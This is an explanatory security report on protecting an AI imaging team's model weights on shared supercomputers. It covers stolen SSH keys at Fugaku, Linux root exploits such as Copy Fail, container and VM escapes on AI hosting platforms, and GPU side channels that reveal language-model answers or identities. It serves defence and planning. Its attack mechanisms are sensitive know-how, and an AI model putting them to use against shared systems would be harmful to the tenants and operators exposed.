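RIKEN also has not said where the intruder tried to use the stolen keys or whether any attempt succeeded. The other institutions may have to provide the answer. *Japan Shuts Down Fugaku Supercomputer After Cyberattack* (Jungco, 2026) warned Fugaku's partners in the Asia-Pacific region about this risk. A partner that finds no sign of the intruder in its login records may have kept them for too short a time.

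### The European intrusions of May 2020

Six years earlier, intruders had already used stolen SSH credentials to spread through European research computing centres. On 11 May 2020 the operator of ARCHER, then Britain's national academic supercomputer, closed it to users after finding that someone had exploited its login nodes. Centres in the German state of Baden-Württemberg closed five clusters on the same day. Within a week, centres in Jülich, Dresden and the Munich area had closed machines or cut off access, and so had CSCS, the Swiss national centre.

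The security team of EGI, a federation of European computing centres, published reports on two incidents that may or may not have been connected. In both, attackers used stolen SSH credentials to move between academic centres. They mined cryptocurrency in one incident, and EGI did not know their purpose in the other. Some of the connections came from research networks in Poland and China where the attackers already had access. The attackers also gained root access on some clusters, which requires a different kind of security weakness from stolen credentials.

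The 2020 attackers came in through the login nodes, as legitimate users do, while the Fugaku intruder came in through a web page. In both cases, the intruders could spread to other centres because credentials for those centres were accessible from the one they had already entered.

Some centres changed their rules afterwards. When ARCHER reopened, users needed a password and a new SSH key with a passphrase, and could not reuse their old ones. CSCS later began issuing keys that expire after 24 hours, and users have to pass multifactor authentication to get one. But no rule covered every centre, and Kyoto University was still introducing multifactor authentication in November 2026. Researchers' habits changed less, and more than half the keys the intruder collected at Fugaku had no passphrase.

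### Why an operator should expect a stolen account

Suppose each of a cluster's 4,000 accounts has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others. This rate is an assumption, chosen to be low. The chance that all 4,000 stay safe is 0.999<sup>4,000</sup>, or about 1.8%. The chance that at least one is stolen is therefore about 98%, and the average is four a year.

Even if the operator halves the yearly risk per account to 0.05%, the chance of at least one stolen account only falls to 86%. To bring that chance below 5%, the operator would have to reduce the risk per account to about 1 in 78,000. Vetting applicants won't achieve this, because honest users can have their accounts stolen too.

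If the imaging team has eight members, the chance that a thief gets one of their accounts in a year is only about 0.8%. But a thief who wants the team's weights can also start from any of the other accounts, as a co-tenant. The team should therefore protect its files as if at least one of its co-tenants were an intruder.

Real accounts are not independent, though. Suppose that half of each account's 0.1% risk comes from a possible break-in at a partner centre. The break-in has a 1% chance of happening in a year and would expose 200 of the 4,000 accounts at once. The average is still four stolen accounts a year, and the chance of at least one theft falls from 98% to about 87%, because more of the thefts now come in the same rare year. But the operator now has a 1% chance of losing 200 accounts together. With independent accounts, the chance of losing even 20 in one year would be about 1 in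 100 million.

An operator who assumed that accounts are stolen independently would prepare for a few thefts at a time, and might have no way to replace hundreds of keys in an afternoon. At the assumed rate, a cluster with 4,000 accounts would take 58 years to lose 233 of them. In the Fugaku case, one intruder collected 233 unprotected keys in four days or less. The keys belong to accounts at various institutions and some may no longer work, but if one in ten still worked, the intruder would have access to 23 accounts from a single break-in.

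Dependence also means that a centre cannot fully control its own security. Even if the university in the earlier example ran its cluster perfectly, a thief could still get in with the key the researcher left on RIKYU.

### What each defence would have stopped

Only one of the common defences addresses how the intruder got into Fugaku. With a **separate management network**, public servers cannot connect to the systems that run the cluster. The internal side can still send out figures for a status page every minute, and an intruder who takes over the page gets only those figures. Katsunari Yoshioka, a security researcher at Yokohama National University, asked soon after the break-in whether Fugaku's key internal systems had been properly isolated from those open to the internet. RIKEN's conditions for reopening suggest that they had not. Separation would probably have confined the intruder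 to the web page and protected the 430 keys. It would have done little in 2020, when the attackers came in through the login nodes, which have to be open to users.

**Multifactor login** would have blocked most of the hops between centres in 2020. In a common form, the centre and the user's phone share a secret, and each combines it with the current time to compute a six-digit code that changes every 30 seconds. A thief who has only the SSH key would have to guess the code, with a one-in-a-million chance per try. At Fugaku, multifactor login would not have kept the intruder away from the dashboard, but it makes the stolen keys nearly useless at any centre that requires it, which is why Kyoto University adopted it so quickly. A fake login page can still pass a code on to the real one within the 30 seconds, and an intruder on a user's laptop can use a session after the user has logged in. Centres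 also tend to exempt automated jobs, which cannot read a code from a phone, and the keys for those jobs are the ones that people store on clusters.

**Short-lived SSH certificates** limit how long a stolen credential is useful. A certificate, signed with the centre's own key, allows a certain public key to log in to a certain account until a certain time. The login node checks the centre's signature instead of keeping a permanent list of users' keys. If certificates lasted 24 hours, a credential that the intruder copied from a home directory on 10 November would have expired by the 11th, four days before RIKEN emailed its users. But the centres that accepted those credentials would have had to use certificates, which RIKEN could not have arranged alone. An intruder who stays on the machine can also steal a new certificate every day. Anyone who stole the centre's signing key could make certificates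 for every account, so it needs far better protection than the user keys it replaces.

Of the stolen Fugaku credentials, 233 had no passphrase and worked at once. The thief would have to crack the passphrases on the other 197, which gave their owners at least some time to cancel those credentials. But a centre cannot enforce a good passphrase, or even any passphrase, on a key that the user keeps elsewhere, because the centre receives only the public half. An intruder who controls a cluster can also capture any passphrase that a user types there. Passphrases would therefore have slowed the 2020 attackers but not reliably stopped them.

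A safer rule is **no stored outbound keys**, which Japan's National Institute of Genetics already gives its users. If everyone on Fugaku had followed it, the intruder would have found no private keys to take. In the 2020 intrusions, each stolen account would have led to fewer others. The rule is harder to follow when a job starts at three in the morning and needs to fetch code while nobody is there to supply a key. The imaging team could instead copy its code to the cluster before submitting the job, from a laptop that holds the key. If a job must fetch something while it runs, the team can give it a key that can only read one code repository, so that a thief could copy the code but not get into an account. Operators could also search home directories for private keys without passphrases and write to the owners.

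**Login anomaly detection** compares each login with the account's usual pattern and raises an alarm when something differs, such as the country. False alarms are the main problem. If a cluster has 2,000 logins a day and a rule wrongly flags 1% of them, staff get 7,300 false alarms a year. With four stolen accounts a year, about one alarm in 1,800 would be real, and staff would soon stop reading them. In 2020 the attackers were harder to detect because they connected from other research networks, as honest collaborators do. A narrower rule works better, such as flagging any address that logs in to five unrelated accounts within an hour. Legitimate users rarely do this, and the rule could have caught someone trying out a batch of stolen keys. At Fugaku the intruder could get in without logging in as a user. Unusual traffic revealed the break-in two days after it began, and RIKEN needed another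 day to confirm it.

**Shared incident warnings** help protect the centres an intruder might try next. In 2020, EGI's reports listed the addresses and files that other operators should look for. RIKEN told the other HPCI institutions about its intrusion 42 hours after confirming it. During that time, the intruder could have tried the stolen keys at centres that had no reason to be suspicious. RIKEN may have wanted to know more first, and it did not publish the number of stolen keys until 20 November. But a partner only needs to know that an intruder has been inside Fugaku to suspend the keys of every user who also has an account there. Kyoto University made its decision before anyone had counted the stolen keys.

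## Separating users on one machine, and what happens when the separation fails

A thief who logs in with a student's stolen account shares a machine with the imaging team, so the safety of the team's weights then depends on *isolation between users*. This means that no user can observe or change another's work unless both have agreed to share it.

A cluster with default settings does not meet this definition, because those settings let users see a good deal of each other's activity. An operator can prevent most of this by changing the settings, but the kernel enforces them, and a single kernel flaw can make nearly all of them ineffective.

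### Settings that hide users from each other

The MIT Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center has worked on shared research clusters for more than two decades. In *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) observe that almost everyone on a research cluster writes software, though few specialise in it. New students arrive every autumn, and nobody can teach them all to write secure code. The centre therefore configures its clusters to feel like a personal machine, where a user's mistakes affect only that user.

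By default, users on the same node can see each other's commands, which sometimes contain a password. A Linux option called `hidepid` hides other users' programs. The centre had already turned it on when a leak in the Slurm scheduler became public in 2020, so the leak did not affect its machines.

Slurm also lets any user see everyone else's queued jobs, including their names and the directories they were submitted from. The `PrivateData` setting limits users to seeing their own jobs.

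Schedulers normally put different users' jobs on the same node, but the centre gives each node to one user at a time. If a researcher's job uses one of a node's four GPUs, only that researcher's other jobs can use the remaining three. Users can log in to a compute node only while they have a job running there.

The owner of a file usually decides who may open it. A postdoc who opens a folder to "everyone" so that one colleague can fetch a file also opens it to all 4,000 other users of the machine. The centre took this choice away from users. Root owns the top level of each home directory, so users cannot let others in, and a modified kernel removes the permission for "everyone" from any file, even when the owner sets it on purpose. Users can share files only through project groups, whose leaders approve each member.

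On the cluster's network, a program can usually connect to any program listening on another node, whoever owns it. Many research programs, including common frameworks for MPI (a standard way for programs on different nodes to exchange messages), do not check who is connecting. The centre wrote a firewall that makes this check for them. When a connection starts, the receiving node queries the sending node for the owner of the program there. It accepts the connection if the same user owns both programs, or if the sender belongs to a group that the receiver has chosen to admit. The firewall examines only the start of a connection, so it does not delay the traffic that follows.

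Researchers also view notebooks and training charts in a web browser. Small web servers on the compute nodes provide these pages, and users who set up the connection by hand can easily expose them to others. The centre sends all such connections through one portal, which requires a login and applies the firewall's rule.

A GPU does not track which user owns the data in its memory. The centre therefore lets only the user whose job is assigned a GPU access that GPU, and clears its memory when the job ends. The centre runs containers with Apptainer, as RIKYU does, and gives users no administrator rights inside them. All the restrictions above also apply inside a container.

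Even with these settings, users can see the names of each other's files in shared temporary folders, and some traffic on the fast interconnect bypasses the firewall. Prout and colleagues give no figures for how many leaks the settings have prevented, and mainly credit them with reducing accidents. Still, most of the settings don't slow computation, so an operator has little reason to leave them off. The modified kernel takes the most work, because staff have to carry its changes over to every emergency update.

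### How Copy Fail gave ordinary users root

On 29 April 2026 the security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), a flaw that let ordinary users become root on nearly every version of Linux released since 2017. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) explains how the flaw works.

Reading from a disk is slow, so the kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory, called the *page cache*. Everyone on the node who opens a file gets the same copy. This is normally safe because the kernel does not let users with read-only access to a file change the copy.

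Copy Fail, a fault in the kernel's encryption functions, broke that rule by letting users overwrite four bytes at a time in the cached copy of any file they could read, as often as they liked. Every Linux system has a few programs that run with root privileges no matter who starts them. One of them switches a user to another account, and it is safe only because it asks for a password first. An attacker could alter the cached copy of such a program and start it, and the kernel would run the altered version as root.

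Containers do not stop this, because all containers on a node share one kernel and one page cache. An attacker inside a container can alter a cached program that the host or another container also uses.

The attack is hard to detect afterwards. The University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026) warned that the kernel never writes the altered copy back to disk, so the file on disk still matches its checksum. Restarting the node removes the altered copy and some of the evidence. The security team of OSG, an American network of research computing sites, told sites that suspected an attack to investigate before restarting (*IMPORTANT Linux Kernel Copy Fail LPE Vulnerability*, 30 April).

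The Copy Fail flaw came from three changes to the kernel in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each was reasonable alone, as were the settings that let the intruder into Fugaku. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at Theori, suspected a weakness in this part of the kernel and gave an AI tool a short description of his idea. The tool found the flaw in about an hour. Theori's demonstration attack was only 732 bytes long and worked unchanged on all four Linux versions the company tested. Attackers no longer needed expertise, because they could download a working program. By the next day the University of Toronto knew of 91 such programs and of reports that people were using them.

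The Linux flaw Copy Fail was officially rated 7.8 out of 10 for severity, because an attacker needs access to the machine first. That rating makes sense for a laptop with one user. Schneier's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026), which calls it the worst Linux flaw in years, points out that tenants of shared machines already have that access.

Once an attacker has root on a node, hiding users' programs from each other and setting strict file permissions no longer protect anyone there. The centre's firewall would also fail, because it relies on the sending node to report who owns a program, and an attacker with root can falsify that report. Giving each node to one user still helps, since the attacker then has root only on a node where the imaging team has no job, but how much it helps depends on what the nodes share.

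### What the centres did and what it cost

The Linux developers had added a fix to the main kernel on 1 April. Most centres run kernels from a distributor, such as Red Hat or Ubuntu, and some were still waiting for their distributor to release the fix when the flaw became public. Those centres had to decide whether to close and what to do with jobs already running.

Penn State found on the morning of 30 April that its cluster was vulnerable. It rebooted the nodes to disable the faulty code, which killed every running job, according to Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-04-30*. Georgia Tech also stopped all jobs, and treating its nearly 2,000 compute nodes took about 23 hours. Its staff acknowledged that the shutdown would hurt people with conference deadlines, according to messages copied by Pingoru's *Georgia Tech IT incident* (2026). Georgia Tech refunded cancelled jobs on two of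 its three clusters.

In Norway, the national operator Sigma2 restricted logins and warned that some jobs might stop. Sigma2's *Security incident, copy.fail* (2026) shows that three clusters were back in production about eight hours after the incident began.

The Swiss university EPFL closed its clusters to new logins but let running jobs continue. Its computing group, SCITAS, was waiting for patches, according to SCITAS's *Security Incident* (2026). SCITAS later reported in *Security Update* that it had checked all the programs in its software collection and replaced passwords and some certificates. EPFL had no common policy, so each unit had to judge the risk for itself.

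CINECA, which runs Italy's Leonardo supercomputer, interrupted all jobs on four clusters on 30 April. Three were back that evening (CINECA's *Access to HPC clusters restored for Galileo100, Pitagora and EFGW* (2026)). Leonardo reopened early the next morning with only one of its two partitions working, and the other was expected to take another day (CINECA's *Access restored for Leonardo and DCGP back in production* (2026)). CINECA did not name the flaw, but the date fits Copy Fail. CINECA's undated notice *ALL CLUSTERS* also announces that running jobs will be killed. It probably concerns something else, because the work that apparently followed it included an upgrade of the Slurm scheduler (CINECA's *LEONARDO*), which would not fix a kernel flaw.

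Closing logins while letting jobs continue keeps out new attackers, but it doesn't stop one whose job is already running. On a machine with RIKYU's job time limit, such a job could run for another four days on an unpatched node. EPFL accepted this risk to save its users' work, while Penn State did the opposite.

A team that saves its work often loses less from a killed job than from a long closure. If the imaging team writes a checkpoint every four hours, a sudden stop loses two hours of work on average. On 64 GPUs that is 128 GPU-hours, worth 38,400 yen at RIKYU's price. A 23-hour closure would deny the team 1,472 GPU-hours, worth about 440,000 yen. The operator wouldn't charge for those hours, but the team would still lose the use of them. Killing the jobs is therefore better if it lets the centre reopen even a few hours sooner, at least for teams with good checkpoints.

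Sigma2 and SCITAS both said they had no sign of misuse. This is weaker evidence that no misuse occurred than it would be after a break-in that leaves changed files on a disk.

### The flaws that followed

Copy Fail was the first of a series. Dirty Frag, which also alters the page cache, became public on 8 May, and a variant called Fragnesia followed on 13 May, according to the University of Cologne (2026). Hyunwoo Kim, who found Dirty Frag, concluded that its patch had accidentally made Fragnesia possible, in an analysis that appears in Solar Designer's *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (2026). A centre that installed the patch immediately was therefore protected from Dirty Frag but exposed to Fragnesia.

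Hamburg University of Technology (TUHH) shut down its cluster on 11 May because of the third serious kernel flaw in three weeks. It had to wait until 18 May for updates, according to TUHH's *Linux pools and HPC have been shut down* (2026).

Sometimes an operator can disable the dangerous function until a patch arrives. Singapore's national centre, NSCC, did this on 17 May for another flaw, CVE-2026-46333, by restricting how one program may inspect another. Debuggers rely on this kind of inspection, so many stopped working on programs already running. Some MPI programs also use it to share memory and avoid copying data twice. They would have failed or hung, so NSCC switched them to a slower method. NSCC's *MPI, Debugger and Profiler Behavior After CVE-2026-46333 Mitigation* (2026) reports that NCCL, the library that most GPU training uses to combine results, was unaffected. The imaging team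 could have kept training there, but would have had trouble diagnosing a frozen run.

Another round of closures followed in July. The centre in Erlangen, Germany, took all its systems offline on 8 July, as many others had done. Its staff built a patched kernel themselves instead of waiting for their distributor, and the first large cluster was running jobs again the next afternoon (NHR@FAU, 2026). Hamburg needed until 20 July to restore all its nodes. The new kernel there also required an update of the parallel file system, according to TUHH's *HPC Partially/Fully Shut Down* (2026), and because that update was overdue, the outage lasted longer.

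Other centres had less disruption. The Free University of Brussels closed logins over a weekend but still let queued jobs start (VUB-HPC (2026)). On 23 July CINECA patched all its clusters without restarting a node, according to CINECA's *Leonardo, G100, Pitagora, EFGW back in production* (2026). The amount of disruption evidently depends on the flaw as well as the centre.

### Escapes from containers on AI platforms

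Rented GPU clouds and hosted model platforms often use containers to separate their customers. This lets attackers target more than the kernel, because a container needs extra software to use a GPU. That software is usually NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, part of which runs on the host with root privileges.

The cloud security company Wiz found two serious flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. In September 2024 it reported that a specially made container could use the toolkit to gain access to the host's entire file system. Wiz found a way around NVIDIA's first fix a few months later. In July 2025 it reported that a privileged part of the toolkit accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious container could use those settings to run the attacker's code as root on the host, and Wiz built one with a three-line build file. On a GPU server with several customers, either flaw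 could have exposed all of them.

Wiz also tested hosted AI platforms in 2024, using ordinary customer accounts. Some common model file formats can contain program code, so a platform that runs a customer's model may also run the customer's code. On Hugging Face, Wiz gained access rights in the surrounding cluster that could have exposed other customers' models. On Replicate, a platform that runs models for software developers, Wiz reached a queue of other customers' requests and could have read or changed them. On SAP's AI service, Wiz reached customers' files and the keys to their cloud accounts. The companies fixed these flaws before Wiz published them.

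The researchers stopped these experiments once they had proved their point, so the results show what an attacker could have done, not how often attackers do it. Copy Fail brought back the same danger in 2026 by a different route, and it also worked from inside containers under Kubernetes, software that many platforms use to distribute containers across their servers. Schneier notes that Kubernetes' default restrictions do not block the function that Copy Fail exploits.

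A separate virtual machine for each customer would have contained the toolkit flaws, because the host that an attacker took over would have been their own virtual machine. It would not have protected Replicate's queue, which served all customers wherever their models ran.

### The argument for stronger boundaries

These incidents support an argument that file permissions and containers are not enough:

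1. On a large shared machine, some account will be in hostile hands.
2. One kernel flaw gives whoever uses that account root.
3. Such flaws keep appearing, and AI finds them faster.
4. A valuable project therefore needs its own virtual machines or whole nodes.

An attacker could plausibly control an account on the cluster. At the rate assumed earlier, thieves steal four accounts a year on a cluster with 4,000 accounts. If each theft goes unnoticed for 30 days, at least one thief has access about 28% of the time. An operator therefore can't assume the cluster will be free of intruders when a new flaw becomes public.

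Attackers have combined stolen accounts with kernel flaws before. The security firm Cado believed that the attackers who broke into European supercomputers in 2020 gained root access through a flaw catalogued in 2019, according to TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs*.

But many kernel flaws are harmless on a given machine, often because they affect a part of the kernel that the machine does not use. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, used a language model to assess all 481 kernel flaws published in a little over three weeks of July. The model rated none of them an emergency for the whole industry, though it found some less common systems at risk. In the same month, Erlangen, Hamburg and Brussels closed clusters because of kernel flaws. The rating and the closures can both be right, because a flaw that hardly matters on a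 web server is urgent on a machine where thousands of people run their own programs.

An attacker may not need a kernel flaw. A flaw in any program that runs as root and accepts requests from users can be enough, and on a cluster the scheduler is the obvious candidate. In September 2026 the company behind the Slurm scheduler released fixes for a group of flaws, listed in Wickberg's release announcement. One let users write files where they had no permission to, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-65107*. Another was a memory error in a part of Slurm running as root (Debian's *CVE-2026-65108*). Root access is therefore somewhat easier to get than assumed in the argument.

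### Whether AI will keep finding them

UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists 13 kernel flaws, from Copy Fail to early August, that can give users root access. That is about one every eight days, so a thief who held an account for a month would have seen three or four new ones. Attack code was public for 12 of the 13, but the university had marked only two as actively exploited.

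AI has helped find and exploit some of these flaws. The hour-long scan that found Copy Fail used AI, although Lee's idea mattered at least as much as the scan. In October, Anthropic reported that it had exploited a flaw in the kernel's network code to run commands as root on certain servers from outside. Ubuntu and Red Hat did not yet have fixes (The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026)). But not everything that AI produces is a new danger. In *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, Rice (2026) complains of a noisy wave of AI-written disclosures and recycled attack code.

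The pace could also be temporary, because many of the flaws are old. Copy Fail had been exploitable for nearly nine years, and others had been in the kernel for 12 and 16 years. If AI is clearing a backlog of old flaws, discoveries should slow once the backlog shrinks, and the kernel will be safer than before. But programmers keep adding new code, and hurried patches can add new flaws, as with Fragnesia. Nobody knows how large the backlog is. An operator planning for the next two or three years should expect more periods with discoveries at the pace of summer 2026.

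### What virtual machines leave open

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a tenant who exploits Copy Fail inside one becomes root only there. To reach other tenants, the attacker still has to get through the hypervisor, which accepts far fewer kinds of request than a full kernel.

Hypervisors have flaws too. In July 2026 Kim disclosed Januscape, a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that had been there for 16 years, according to UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026). Kim's public demonstration crashes the host from inside a virtual machine, which stops every tenant on it. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reports that an attacker can also use the flaw to gain root access to the host. A month before disclosing Januscape, Kim had published ITScape, a virtual machine escape for computers with Arm processors (The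 CyberSec Guru's *Januscape (CVE-2026-53359)*).

Google's rewards give a rough idea of how much harder it is to break out of a virtual machine than to get past a kernel. It paid $250,000 for Januscape and $92,337 for Bad Epoll, a flaw that gives an ordinary user root (gHale (2026), in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*). By that measure, a virtual machine is only about three times as strong a barrier as a kernel, though the comparison is loose because the rewards came from different programmes.

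The risk also depends on configuration. Januscape affects *nested virtualization*, in which one virtual machine runs inside another (Arnold, 2026, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*). Few AI projects need this, and operators can remove the risk by turning it off. On Linux versions that let every user start virtual machines, an ordinary user could use Januscape to become root on the host (Linux Pro Magazine, *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs*). A cluster that adds virtual machines for safety could therefore become less safe if it offers them to everyone.

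The tenant also has more work to do. When a kernel flaw affected virtual machines on CINECA's cloud, the centre planned to send users instructions for dealing with it themselves (CINECA's *Access to HPC clusters blocked and action required on Cloud VMs*). A hospital team with no system administrator might leave its kernel unpatched for months.

### What whole nodes leave open

If no one else can use the imaging team's nodes, an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can become root only on some other node. This setup needs no hypervisor, and training runs at full speed.

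However, other people used the nodes before the team did. If the previous user became root and altered a program in memory, the change could still be there when the team's job starts. Restarting each node between users removes anything that exists only in memory. If a restart takes ten minutes, a four-day job loses 0.17% of its time. A more skilled attacker might alter the node's disk or the built-in software of its components, and a restart does not undo those changes.

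Shared storage is the bigger weakness. A cluster's file servers commonly trust a compute node to report which user is requesting a file. Many refuse requests from root, but someone with root access to a node can act as any user on it, including a member of the imaging team. An attacker who rented one GPU and gained root on its node could therefore copy the team's weights from the group area without accessing any of the team's 16 nodes. Some file systems can require cryptographic proof of each user's identity or limit a node to one project's folders. An operator who sells whole nodes as a security measure should use one of these protections.

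The scheduler has a similar weakness. Many Slurm clusters use a program called MUNGE to prove which user sent a request, and all the nodes in a cluster hold the same secret key. Anyone with root access on one node can read the key and send requests in any user's name. Wickberg (2026), in *MUNGE security issue (CVE-2026-25506)*, warned in February that an attacker who gets this key immediately undermines Slurm's security, and advised treating a flaw that exposed the key like one that gives users root access.

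File servers can be vulnerable themselves. In November 2026 the security company OpenSec disclosed a 12-year-old flaw in the Linux program that serves files over NFS, a common protocol for sharing files between computers. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could take control of it without an account, and OpenSec's AI system built a working attack on its own (OpenSec's *NFS2ROOT (CVE-2026-99362)* (2026)). Compute nodes have to reach their file servers, so on an unpatched cluster that uses NFS, any tenant might have been able to take over the file server, even if each tenant had separate nodes.

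The team can protect its stored files by encrypting them before they leave its nodes. Each of the 16 nodes would encrypt about 61 GB of a 980 GB checkpoint, which takes about half a minute at 2 GB per second, a realistic speed for one processor core. The key must be kept off the shared storage, or an attacker who steals the files could steal it too. A team member can supply the key when the job starts, though this is inconvenient if the job starts overnight.

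### What whole nodes cost

Reserving whole nodes adds no cost to the imaging project's main job, which fills its 16 nodes anyway. A small test that needs only one GPU, however, would leave the node's other three idle. Ten hours of such tests a week would waste 30 GPU-hours, or 9,000 yen, compared with the more than 3 million yen a week the project pays for training.

The rule leaves many GPUs idle if an operator applies it to everyone. Suppose single-GPU jobs use 20% of a full cluster's GPU time, and each belongs to a user with nothing else to run. If each job took a whole four-GPU node, these jobs would occupy 80% of the cluster. The remaining jobs already use 80%, so total demand would reach 160% of capacity. Lincoln Laboratory's version of the rule wastes less capacity when one user has many small jobs, since they can share a node. A centre with thousands of occasional users would do better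 to reserve whole nodes for the projects that need them.

### Fast patching as the alternative

An operator could also keep tenants on shared machines and fix each flaw quickly. Sigma2 fixed a flaw in eight hours, which shows that this can work, and each fix protects every tenant at once.

How quickly a cluster is patched depends partly on how much disruption the operator will accept. In June the Ohio Supercomputer Center restarted its nodes one by one as they became free, so that running jobs were unaffected. According to its *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026), this took from 11 to 22 June. Some nodes ran the vulnerable kernel for days after the work began. Speed also depends on support contracts. The company behind Slurm told its paying customers about the September flaws on 19 August and gave them patches on request, two weeks before the public fix. UC Davis planned its update around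 the public fix, according to *Emergency Slurm update September 2nd* (2026).

Patching also cannot help before a patch exists. In October a bug bounty programme sent reports of six Linux flaws to public mailing lists, including working attack code for one that had no finished fix. The fix for Dirty Frag had missed the code path containing this flaw. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a restriction that should block the published attack, but it disables a function that containers running without root privileges need. A cluster that relied on such containers would have had to stop using them or remain exposed to the attack.

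The remaining option is to close the machine until a patch arrives, as Hamburg did for a week in May. The University of Tartu in Estonia was quicker. Its computing services had seven hours of disruption over Copy Fail, according to Pingoru's *UTHPC incident* (2026). Pingoru also recorded 18 hours of disruption for 9 July and almost 24 for 23 July. Some jobs kept running during these three incidents, which add up to about 49 hours in 85 days, or 2.4% of the time, an amount of disruption most research projects can tolerate.

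Fast patching is therefore the right policy for the cluster as a whole, but the imaging team needs extra protection in case it fails. Reserving whole nodes is the cheapest addition, as long as the operator restarts them first and the team encrypts what it stores. Virtual machines would suit the team better on a rented cloud, where the provider already offers them and maintains the hypervisor. In either case, the team's test jobs should use made-up scans, because those jobs are the most likely to share a node with someone outside the team.

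## Leaks through shared GPUs, interconnects and model servers

If the imaging team tests its code on made-up scans, an attacker on the same node finds no patient data to steal. The attacker may still work out what kind of model the team is running without opening any of its files.

A *side channel* leaks information through timing, memory traffic, power use or other traces of a computation, even when the kernel enforces every permission correctly. An attacker who uses Copy Fail makes the kernel do something its rules forbid, whereas someone who uses a side channel does only what every tenant may do, such as timing their own programs. The logs therefore usually show nothing unusual, and software updates often don't help, because the leak comes from sharing the hardware.

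### How one program can sense another

Most timing side channels depend on *contention*, the slowdown when two programs need the same hardware at once. Suppose Anna and Ben each have their own GPU in the same server. Anna's program repeatedly reads a small piece of its own data from the server's main memory and times each read. A read takes about 845 nanoseconds while Ben's GPU is idle. When Ben's GPU starts writing to main memory, Anna's reads take about 1,180 nanoseconds because both GPUs have to wait for the same *memory controller*, the circuit that handles requests to that memory.

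Anna can tell when Ben's GPU starts and stops writing, but not what it writes. If she knows that Ben's language model produces 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and her reads are slow for 12 seconds, she can infer that the model's answer was about 240 tokens long.

The read times in this example come from *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers spied on language models that kept part of their data in main memory. When their program could detect where one answer ended and the next began, it ranked the answers by length almost perfectly. It did this in six of nine runs with the larger models. Sometimes it could also detect refusals, because they tend to be short. It could not do so with Mistral-7B, which answered nearly all the questions it was supposed to refuse.

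The attack also could not separate answers less than about a second apart, and it found no measurable leak from a production-style server that wrote to main memory in short bursts. But the experiment shows that tenants with separate GPUs still share hardware that can leak information.

### Data left in GPU memory

Data can leak without a timing attack because it can stay in the GPU's memory after a program ends, until another program overwrites it. Prout and colleagues explain that the GPU does not clear the data itself because it cannot detect that it is about to be reassigned to another user.

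*LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, disclosed a flaw of this kind in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. The flaw affected *local memory*, a small, fast area for numbers the GPU is working on. The company's researchers wrote a program that read data the previous program had left in local memory. By running it repeatedly while another user chatted with a language model on the same GPU, they could reconstruct the model's answers, even when the program and the model ran in separate containers.

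On one AMD card, each question to the language model leaked about 181 MB of data, according to an author's summary of *LeftoverLocals*. The text reconstructed from the leaked data contained errors, such as "Facebook" where the model had written a similar company's name, TechRepublic's *Attackers Could Eavesdrop on AI Conversations on GPUs* reports.

LeftoverLocals is a borderline side channel, because the attacker reads the data itself instead of inferring it. The attack broke no access rule only because the affected GPUs had no rule for that memory. Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, and Qualcomm released patches for some devices. The author's undated summary still lists AMD's devices as affected. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, notes that the researchers did not observe the problem on NVIDIA's GPUs, but earlier academic work had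 found similar leaks on them, according to the *LeftoverLocals* paper.

Data can also remain in the server's main memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tested this by putting marked phrases into prompts for a language model that ran partly on a GPU. After two further requests, all 16 phrases were still in a copy of the main memory. Wiping the memory added little overhead and removed much of this data, but not all of it. A co-tenant would normally need root access to read another user's main memory, so the leftover data mainly increases the damage an attacker can do with a kernel flaw.

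### Timing on a divided GPU

Many jobs are too small to keep a GPU busy, so operators let several users share one. By default, programs sharing an NVIDIA GPU take turns. In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues ran a program that did almost nothing and measured how long it waited while another program took its turn. Because different neural networks use their turns differently, a classifier trained on these waiting times could identify which of 20 models another user was training, with an average F1 score of 94%. (An F1 score combines missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect.) When other programs also used the GPU, the average fell to 74%, and to 50% in the worst case.

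*Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) is NVIDIA's stricter way of dividing a GPU. It creates up to seven instances, each with its own processors, memory and section of the *cache*, a fast store for recently used data. NVIDIA presents this as protection against attacks through the cache, but researchers keep finding parts that the instances still share. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) describes one of them, a table that records where data is in memory. NVIDIA says it has closed the leak through this table in its Hopper-generation GPUs.

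Gu, Levine and colleagues, in *Behind Bars*, found another leak on Hopper GPUs. A program runs on a GPU as many short routines. Starting one triggers a *memory barrier*, which keeps memory operations in the right order but also slows certain reads in the other instances by around 1%. A language model can start thousands of routines for a single answer, and their timing depends on the model's structure. By timing their own reads, the researchers identified which of 20 models was running in another instance, with an F1 score of 94%. Once they knew the model, their count of the tokens in its answer was exactly right 97.4% of the time.

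The exact counts require the model to handle one request at a time, which a busy server doesn't do. On NVIDIA's older A100, starting a routine does not trigger a barrier, and the attack fails.

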